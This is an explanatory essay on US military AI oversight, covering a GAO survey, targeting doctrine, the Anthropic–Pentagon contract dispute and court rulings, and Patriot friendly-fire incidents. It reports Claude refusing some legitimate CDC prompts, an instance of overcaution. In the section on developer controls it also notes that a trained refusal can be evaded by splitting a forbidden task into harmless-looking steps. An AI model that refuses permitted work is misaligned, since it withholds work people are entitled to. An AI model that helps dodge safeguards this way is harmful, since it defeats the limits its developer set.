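Pentagon officials had counted 378 uses of AI across the department by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO surveyed ten of the department's organisations, including the Army, the Navy, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, about one project each. The projects included automatic target recognition and "agentic" AI, which carries out a series of steps by itself. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

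Four of the ten respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. Engineers build a system to meet its requirements, and testers check the finished product against them. If nobody writes monitoring into the requirements, a contractor has little reason to build it. Three respondents did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's output after deployment, and the other seven expected someone would.

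Six said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations. Looking for risks is part of building a system responsibly, so the four that had identified none may deserve more attention. Every organisation had taken at least one step to apply the tenet on governance. Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, but only seven had taken steps to define the oversight activities.

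GAO warned that the survey does not generalise to the whole department, so it can't show how common the problem is. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 12 to 74 percent of all projects. The survey does show that more than one of the ten projects got under way without the tenets shaping its requirements. Respondents had reason to make their own work look good to an auditor, so their admissions are stronger evidence than their assurances. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and their teams may still add what is missing.

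Some of the obstacles were practical, and the Pentagon could not remove them just by ordering people to take the tenets more seriously. A Marine Corps respondent reported that tools for applying the tenets were not available on classified systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). An Air Force respondent complained that suppliers' proprietary models revealed too little about their data and algorithms.

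The survey also ended about five months before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued his "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, so it cannot measure the strategy's effects. GAO does record that the strategy changed, on paper, what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. Under the 2021 tenets, the term meant oversight, testing and monitoring. It now also includes using models free of supplier usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

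### Empty posts and a smaller test office

The Responsible AI Division is supposed to help the rest of the department apply the tenets. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation. The council through which the services share advice on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 (Military Times, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, 2026). Officials from four organisations said that collaboration could have eased problems they had during that gap. By April 2026 the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 implementation plan.

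Competition with China does not explain all of this. The council stopped meeting before Hegseth took office, and officials blamed other work, including guidance on generative AI and a government-wide effort to manage AI risk. A safeguard can therefore lapse because a few overworked people are busy with other tasks. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

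The reorganisation may have more lasting effects. In August 2025 the Pentagon made its chief digital and AI officer, who oversees the division, report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Emil Michael, who holds the research post, has pressed for a revised directive and is one of the officials most eager for faster adoption, so the staff who promote caution now work under him.

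Hegseth defended accepting the risk in a January speech, arguing that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reported. In the two-state model, this means that l, the loss from being the only state to hold back, is larger than c, the harm that a state does to itself. He may be right about some systems. But the Pentagon would learn the size of c through monitoring, and three of GAO's ten respondents did not know whether their systems would be monitored.

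The Pentagon has also cut back its independent testing. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both Congress and the secretary. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, roughly half its previous size. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The individual services still run their own tests, but the cuts leave fewer people outside the services to notice when a programme has not tested its weapon rigorously enough.

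### A doctrine that anticipates AI acting first

The April 2026 targeting doctrine, which forecasts AI that acts while humans monitor, is unclassified, but the Pentagon has not published it. The latest public edition dates from 2018. The previous update came in September 2024, under the Biden administration. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the new edition took several years and drew on exercises and wargames, so some of the thinking behind it may predate Hegseth's push for speed.

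The revision is more cautious about present uses of AI than about future ones. It warns commanders against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and an appendix on past attempts to automate targeting cautions that "automation is not a replacement for human thinking". Commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tools they use. The revision also adds material on reducing harm to civilians. It came weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Bloomberg could not establish whether the revision reflected lessons from the Iran war.

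The Pentagon told Bloomberg that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Taken literally, that is hard to reconcile with the automatic missile defences on American warships, unless the Pentagon does not count those as AI. The statement may well be accurate for attacks on people and buildings, but it leaves open how long the person overseeing the AI has to decide, what that person can see, and how often anyone overrules it.

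Those details are becoming more important because the Pentagon wants to shorten the process. In June 2026 it announced a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, promised that the network would keep "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". That month, Tucker (2026) reported on an agentic AI tool intended to give US commanders new target options "within seconds". If software proposes options that quickly, human review may become the slowest step, and a commander in a hurry will want to shorten that too.

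### When approval takes seconds

Critics at a September hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Whether it does depends partly on how many people review the targets. If one team had reviewed the roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the Iran war one at a time for 24 hours straight, it would have had less than a minute and a half for each. Fifty teams working in parallel could have spent more than an hour on each. The speed of the software therefore does not show whether the review was serious, and the number of people who took part is not public.

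Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's advice too readily, even against other evidence. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to accept such advice even when it is good. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who answered questions about the 2023 directive, and Lauren Kahn tested for both in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Their experiment involved 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

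Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an enemy. Some then received a recommendation and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know who would switch, and when. They varied whether the advice came from a human analyst or an AI, and how competent the adviser was supposed to be. They also measured participants' knowledge of AI, including experience using it, and their confidence in their own ability.

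People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little more knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little skill overrate themselves. The difficulty of the task, participants' confidence and the description of the adviser's competence also affected whether participants switched answers.

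The participants were members of the public looking at aircraft on a screen, with no lives at stake. Trained officers might do better, or they might do worse after a week of little sleep. A change of mind also isn't always a sign of bias, since good advice should change some answers. Even so, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that putting a person in the loop is always equally useful. It also suggests that a short introductory course could be risky if it teaches officers enough to trust a system but not enough to see where it fails. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that the shortage of staff could make it harder to teach AI literacy across the force.

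The most detailed reporting on quick approval in a real war comes from Gaza. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham, writing for +972 Magazine and Local Call, described an Israeli system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 as suspected militants. Another system, the Gospel, recommended buildings to attack.

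The officers said that the army checked a few hundred of Lavender's results by hand early in the war, found it about 90 percent accurate, and then let staff adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind each name. One recalled spending about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, one person working eight-hour days could approve 37,000 names in 26 days. If the 10 percent error rate held across the list, about 3,700 names would be wrong.

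A check of this kind can catch only the mistakes it is designed to find. Confirming that the target is a man would catch a case where the system had picked out a woman, but not one where the man was a police officer, a militant's relative, or someone who had been given a militant's old phone. An officer who could consult independent evidence might catch those errors, but that takes time. Requiring a person's approval restrains an attack only when that person can learn something the software's assessment did not include and is free to act on it.

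The Israeli military disputed the report. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's orders. Part of the military's response described what its rules require, whereas the officers described what they did. No independent inspector has published an audit that could settle the dispute. The six officers were anonymous, but several gave similar accounts of how brief the checks were.

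Even if the officers are right, people chose the 20 seconds, not the software. The officers described superiors who kept demanding more targets and had decided how many civilian deaths to accept in a strike on a junior militant. An army with the same priorities and no AI might also have approved attacks carelessly, though it would have run out of names sooner. AI can also slow a bad attack down. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg they hoped for automatic checks against public sources such as Google Maps, which could flag anomalies for a person to review.

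### What the Senate committee wants to put into law

Pentagon officials can rewrite the directive and the doctrine without approval from outside the executive branch. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed limiting that power. On 10 June 2026 it finished its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual defence policy law, and included a framework for autonomous weapons and military AI. The committee's Republican majority accepted the framework, which largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed and draws heavily on another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

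The draft repeats the directive's phrase about appropriate levels of human judgment and specifies more of what that judgment involves. Human operators must be able to supervise a system and to intervene or shut it down. The system must have a fail-safe that lets them take manual control, give them adequate data for monitoring, and keep records of the data and logic behind its selection of targets.

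The supervision rule's effect depends on how the Pentagon interprets it. The Army's hypothetical loitering munition dives on the first tank it recognises. If supervision requires a working radio link until impact, the Army would have to add one, which an enemy could jam. The munition would have to break off its attack if it lost contact, and this would restrict how the Army could use it. If a link at launch is enough, the Army would change very little.

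The rule on records could matter more for software that recommends targets, provided the law covers that software. After a strike on a school, investigators could use the records to find out why the system had recommended the building. If the records also showed how long each officer spent on a target, they would reveal approvals that took only seconds.

The committee's bill would also write into law the senior review that the directive requires, and set standards for testing. President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive, but if the bill passed as drafted, officials could no longer abolish the review by issuing a new version. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation would have to make sure that systems work as expected against an adversary who adapts, which would add work for an office that may lose two-thirds of its budget.

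A new repository would collect data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are useful because they happen more often than disasters and reveal the same faults. But people can report only what they notice, so the repository would miss many incidents involving systems that nobody monitors.

Almost all of this consists of safeguards. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and it did not prohibit weapons that select and attack people. The clearest limit in the draft is a ban on using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Congress had already declared in the defence policy act for fiscal 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The new text would turn that statement of policy into a prohibition. It would still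 allow AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill. A president with a few minutes to decide could therefore still approve an AI recommendation too hastily.

Congress created the testing office in 1983, and major weapons generally cannot enter full production until it has reported on their operational tests. Hegseth could not abolish that step, but he could halve the staff who carry it out. The same could happen if Congress wrote the review of autonomous weapons into law. Officials would still have to sign, but fewer people would check what they were signing. A law is harder to repeal than a directive, but American courts rarely second-guess the armed forces' choice of weapons. Its effect would therefore depend mostly on how closely Congress kept watch over the Pentagon, which it can do by demanding records, questioning officials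 and withholding money.

### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The framework is not law. On 17 November the House and Senate still had to agree on a joint text of the defence policy bill and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). By early December there was no public sign that they had done so. The House has its own version, and its negotiators would have to accept the Senate's AI rules. Some House members have supported parts of them. Subramanyam co-wrote one of the bills behind the Senate draft, and Republican Ken Buck joined Democrats in 2023 in seeking to ban nuclear launch by AI. Interest from individual members does not establish that the House version contains an equivalent framework.

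The largest obstacles are disagreements in Congress that have little to do with AI, over how much to spend on defence and how to respond if military action against Iran resumes. Senator Tim Kaine, a member of the Armed Services Committee, expects the policy bill and the spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", as Defense Daily's *Kaine* reported. A budget dispute could therefore delay rules on autonomous weapons that few negotiators object to. But Congress has passed a defence policy act every year for more than six decades, so its members are used to reaching agreement.

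If they fail before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the bill lapses and someone has to introduce it again. The new Congress may be friendlier to it. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed, whose text the committee largely adopted, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). In September he, Coons and Senator Mark Warner wrote that they were concerned agencies were putting rapid AI adoption ahead of effective governance.

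President Trump could still veto a stricter bill. Democrats have at least 255 seats in the House and 55 in the Senate, counting allied independents, well short of the two-thirds they would need to override him. Reed will need either Republican votes or a bill the president is willing to sign. The version his committee approved in June, which endorses autonomous weapons while regulating them, already had Republican support.

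## Can AI developers hold limits of their own on military use?

Unlike a defence secretary, an AI developer cannot order officers to follow its limits on military use. It can write restrictions into a contract, train its model to decline certain tasks, keep the model on computers it controls, or refuse to sell. These means were tested in 2026, when Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on its Claude models and the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain.

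### What a developer controls on a classified network

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how Claude is deployed on classified networks, which are closed to the public internet and to people without clearance. Once Anthropic hands the finished model to the Pentagon or a prime contractor, the company cannot read users' prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. This account comes from Anthropic's executives, but the government offered no evidence against it.

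Under these conditions, a contract restrains only a customer who means to keep it or fears exposure. Lin called Anthropic's restrictions "purely contractual" because the company had no technical way to enforce them and could not see how the Pentagon used Claude. It would learn of a breach only through a leak or a remark from someone in the supply chain. Asking questions can also hurt the developer. When an Anthropic executive commented to a military software vendor about Claude's use in an operation, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, cited the comment as a sign of hostility. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

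A refusal trained into a model still works once the model is on the network, even with nobody from the developer watching. But the model has only the information that users give it. An analyst who asks it to count the vehicles in a photograph does not have to mention that a weapon will use the answer, so engineers could get around a trained refusal by splitting a forbidden task into harmless-looking steps. Trained refusals can also block work that the developer never meant to forbid. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, America's public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners arranged a fix.

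Running the model on its own servers would give a developer the strongest continuing control, because it could watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Commercial Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, can't block anything. It only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see. Hosting by the developer is also the control commanders have the most reason to reject, because a contract dispute or a broken connection could leave them without the tool in a battle.

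A developer that refuses to sell does not have to rely on the customer's honesty or the model's judgment. However, refusing does not remove a model the customer has already installed, and the customer can still buy from another developer. A government might also try to override the refusal. The Pentagon, for example, threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence.

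### From a $200 million agreement to a blacklist

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then the company had received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Throughout this period, its terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. They were otherwise looser than its commercial terms, and by January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

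In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, which summarises a later court filing by Anthropic, dates this demand to September. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except the bans on autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance.

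Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare because Claude could not yet do it reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI lets a government learn far more about its citizens than lawmakers expected when they wrote the existing rules. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

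On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the wording. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile because together they imply that Anthropic is both dangerous and indispensable.

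Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. As worded, this ban covered even work unrelated to defence.

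Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It was based on a four-page memo by Michael, which warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. The next day Anthropic received the notice, and Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

The original agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, but Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it multiple billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, at least 20 times as much. More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company with doubts about being associated with it. A government therefore has much more leverage over a developer than its own contracts provide, because it can also frighten the developer's other customers.

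### Why two courts reached different results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to suspend the other designation on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were unwilling to manage the Pentagon's AI purchases during a war to spare one company financial harm.

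Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August. The law at issue, Section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010 and concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The government no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude after delivery, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, and Lin traced that distrust to the company's public criticism. Michael's memo listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and had denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that the designation violated the statute.

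The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. (The Clearinghouse's summary says Henderson argued that Anthropic did meet the law's definition of a risk, but it probably omits a "not", because that would be an odd reason to dissent.) This designation was made under Section 4713 of Title 41, a broader law passed in 2018. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law covers the risk that "any person", hostile or not, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it.

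The majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so the Pentagon did not have to show malice. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but held that the definition depends on what the company does. Anthropic trains Claude before delivery and admits that it builds in restrictions on what Claude will do. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court also relied on past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them.

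| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Lack of a hearing beforehand | Violated due process | Harmless |
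| Result | Blocks this designation, the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors | Pentagon may remove Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |

The different wording of the statutes explains much of the split, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. But the wording can't explain the disagreement about whether Anthropic's criticism influenced Hegseth, because he made both designations in the same days and for the same stated reasons.

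The timing gives some support to the majority's view. Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and the government acted only after he rejected its contract term. Lin answered that the Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years while praising Claude, and that nobody there mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute became public. The government also told her court that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If the government believed that, signing the contract would not have removed the risk. Lin's account explains more of what officials did, including Michael's email about a nearly finished deal. But her case also covered more events, including the angry posts by Trump and Hegseth and the boycott of Anthropic by contractors, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing a narrower order.

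At the hearing in May, Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", while Henderson criticised Hegseth's decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Rao's description is fair, though it also fits every large AI model the Pentagon might buy instead. Opacity can justify more testing of all suppliers, but the Pentagon needed a reason specific to Anthropic to exclude it alone. The majority found that reason in the company's restrictions and its refusal to lift them.

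The ruling makes it legally risky for other developers to train a model to refuse certain tasks, which is the one limit that keeps working inside a classified network. On this reading, a company that does so has shown that it can manipulate the product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the same reasoning would apply to a logistics firm that won't send staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over an unpaid bill.

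On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, preferably before all its judges. The government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Courts seldom grant such requests, but on 20 November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, judged a rehearing likely, because in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. By early December there was no public sign of a decision or a settlement.

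Neither court held that a developer can make the Pentagon accept its restrictions. Lin herself wrote that the department was free to choose its supplier. The courts disagreed about what the government may do, beyond choosing another supplier, to a company that refuses its terms.

### What other developers accepted

Google gave up its limit before the Pentagon made its demand. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video, the company pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It removed the pledge from its AI principles in February 2025. Two of its executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained the change in a blog post, citing a global competition for AI leadership and arguing that democracies should lead. Rivalry and the prospect of government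 business gave Google enough reason to drop the pledge without any official threatening to blacklist it. According to Michael, Google was among the suppliers that had accepted the Pentagon's terms by May 2026.

OpenAI, which had dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, announced an agreement with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth broke with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, which sounded close to what Anthropic had asked for. But the contract language OpenAI published allowed all lawful purposes. It barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already required human control. The clause adds little to Directive 3000.09, which doesn't require approval of each attack, and would weaken automatically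 if the Pentagon loosened the directive.

OpenAI also said it would run the model in the cloud with its own safety systems and keep cleared staff involved. If that description is accurate, OpenAI retained more technical control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov. In an internal memo that the press later obtained, Amodei called OpenAI's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just won business Anthropic had lost, but his complaint is understandable, because a safety layer that is allowed to block only unlawful uses doesn't let the developer enforce limits of its own, however well it works.

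Some employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, in their personal capacities. Employee pressure can create a limit, as it did with Google's 2018 pledge, but in this case it did not stop either company from signing.

### Did replacement make the restrictions useless?

According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael told CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". If he is right, the department replaced its supplier within nine months, though it could not do so at once. US forces used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and by Slotkin's account they still relied on it in May. Replacing Claude was expensive for other companies too. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members faced terminated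 contracts and had to re-engineer products that contained Claude.

Michael also said in the interview that Anthropic forbade using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. That is hard to reconcile with both courts' accounts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit's opinion names only the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Michael may have been thinking of the stricter terms for commercial customers.

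The restrictions barely limited what the Pentagon can do with AI. Other suppliers agreed to the two uses Anthropic refused, and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon had planned to use Claude for either. While Claude was in service, the restrictions permitted its most consequential known use, finding targets in Iran, as long as people decided whether to strike them.

The limits did restrict what Anthropic's own product would be used for, at least on paper, which matters to a company that thinks the use is wrong. But if the objection is that language models are too unreliable to control weapons, replacing Claude with a competitor's model leaves the danger in place. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models, which gives no reason to expect a competitor's model to make fewer fatal mistakes. The Pentagon's own tests might still catch a bad model, but the supplier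 would no longer be warning against the use.

A joint refusal would have been harder to get around. Developers face something like the prisoner's dilemma in the two-state model, but with a customer who rewards the developer that drops its limits and punishes the one that keeps them. If Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had insisted on the same two restrictions, Hegseth could not have told Amodei that he had other vendors who would never raise the issue. He might have turned to smaller companies or had the department build its own model, but either would have taken longer.

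Refusal is also more effective while a developer leads its competitors. In April, while the designation was in litigation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. News reports said the National Security Agency had begun deploying it. Officials were willing to deal with a blacklisted supplier when it had something they could not easily get elsewhere.

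Anthropic survived its refusal, and investors valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public in November. Other developers may not fare as well. Lin's injunction had blocked the government-wide ban and the boycott by contractors since March, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have done if everything Trump and Hegseth ordered had taken effect. A smaller developer with fewer commercial customers might not have been able to afford even the lawsuit.

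### Who should decide?

The first argument for the government's position is accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defence secretary and cut his budget, but neither can dismiss the chief executive of a software company. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. A supplier also lacks the secret intelligence that might justify an alarming use. And if every supplier added its own moral rules to the law, a commander whose system combined parts from six companies would have to obey six sets of rules that no legislature had debated.

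Commanders also need tools that behave predictably. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* reports that Katsas described the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Michael claimed that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a restriction. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. If Michael's account is right, though, his objection is a good one, because an officer facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company's permission.

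Makers, however, know how their products fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that his proposals reflected the limits and failure modes of Anthropic's models and that he was not second-guessing how the Pentagon conducts operations. Similarly, a manufacturer can refuse to certify its helicopter engines above a certain altitude without claiming command of the air force. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026) reported that former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials went further and argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI.

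Limiting the military to "lawful" uses also restricts it less than it seems to, because the Pentagon writes many of the rules for its own weapons, including the directive it is now under orders to revise. A company that accepted all lawful uses in January therefore agreed in advance to whatever the department permits by December. This weakens the argument from democracy, because the officials who decide which uses are acceptable also want to use the product. Congress could answer this objection by setting some limits in statute, as the Senate's draft defence bill would begin to do.

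Amodei's two restrictions are not equally strong. His case against autonomous weapons is mainly technical, so it will weaken as models become more reliable. He opposes mass surveillance because the law has fallen behind, which better engineering won't fix. On surveillance, the government can fairly reply that a company should ask Congress to change the law. But a citizen who thinks a lawful programme is wrong may decline to work on it while asking for a new law, and it is hard to see why a company should not be free to do the same.

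How predictable a limit is depends on how the developer imposes it. A contract clause is the most predictable, because both sides agree to it before delivery. A trained refusal can interrupt a user unexpectedly in the middle of a task, and remote control lets a developer change its mind during a war. So the limit that commanders can most easily accept is also the one a developer is least able to enforce. The Pentagon had good reason to demand thorough testing and to reject any arrangement that left Anthropic with remote control, though by the time of Lin's ruling it no longer claimed that Anthropic had any.

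The accountability argument justifies the Pentagon in buying from someone else, but not in forbidding a defence contractor to use Claude for its payroll, as Hegseth's announcement of 27 February would have done. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but a supplier that the Pentagon can replace has no veto, and three days earlier he had told Amodei that he had many other vendors. The accusation would be stronger against a developer with a capability that no competitor could match, but a government that feared depending on one would do better to keep several suppliers than to punish one for refusing.

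## When is a limit worth keeping even if no rival follows?

A state should keep a limit, even if no rival follows, when dropping it would hurt the state more than the advantage a rival would gain if the state kept it. Dropping a limit might do that much harm if it lets the state use an unreliable weapon. The weapon's mistakes may kill the state's own troops, escalate a conflict that commanders want to contain, drive away allies, or put the state's forces in breach of the law.

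Advocates of restraint often make a weaker argument. Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute in 2026, urges powerful countries to adopt voluntary national safeguards because they share an interest in avoiding disasters and unintended escalation. But a shared interest does not make it worthwhile for one state to keep a limit if rivals do not. States in a prisoner's dilemma also share an interest in mutual restraint, yet each does better by abandoning restraint, whatever the other does.

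### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system with a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, and missile launchers. Its crew can approve each shot or let the system fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, published in 2004, the computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was not working. The battery also had no link to the wider air defence network, whose operators might have recognised the plane. A person approved the shot, but the crew had about a minute to decide and little information beyond the computer's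 wrong classification.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet after reporting a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the crew brought their launchers to readiness while the system was set to fire automatically, and it launched two interceptors. Between this shootdown and the earlier one, an American F-16 pilot was warned that a radar had locked on to him. He fired at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery, and damaged it.

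The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriots had also engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were therefore against friendly aircraft. But coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, so the system shot down a friendly plane only about once every 20,000 flights. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even if the computer very rarely misread an aircraft, a sizeable share of its alarms would be false.

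The board found that the system's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for the attack its designers expected, a missile barrage that would leave crews no time to question the software. But Iraq fired few missiles and its air force did not fly. Since anti-radiation missiles usually come from aircraft, crews would have taken little risk by waiting for confirmation before firing at a suspected one. For that kind of target, a rule requiring confirmation would have been worth keeping whether or not Iraq adopted a similar rule.

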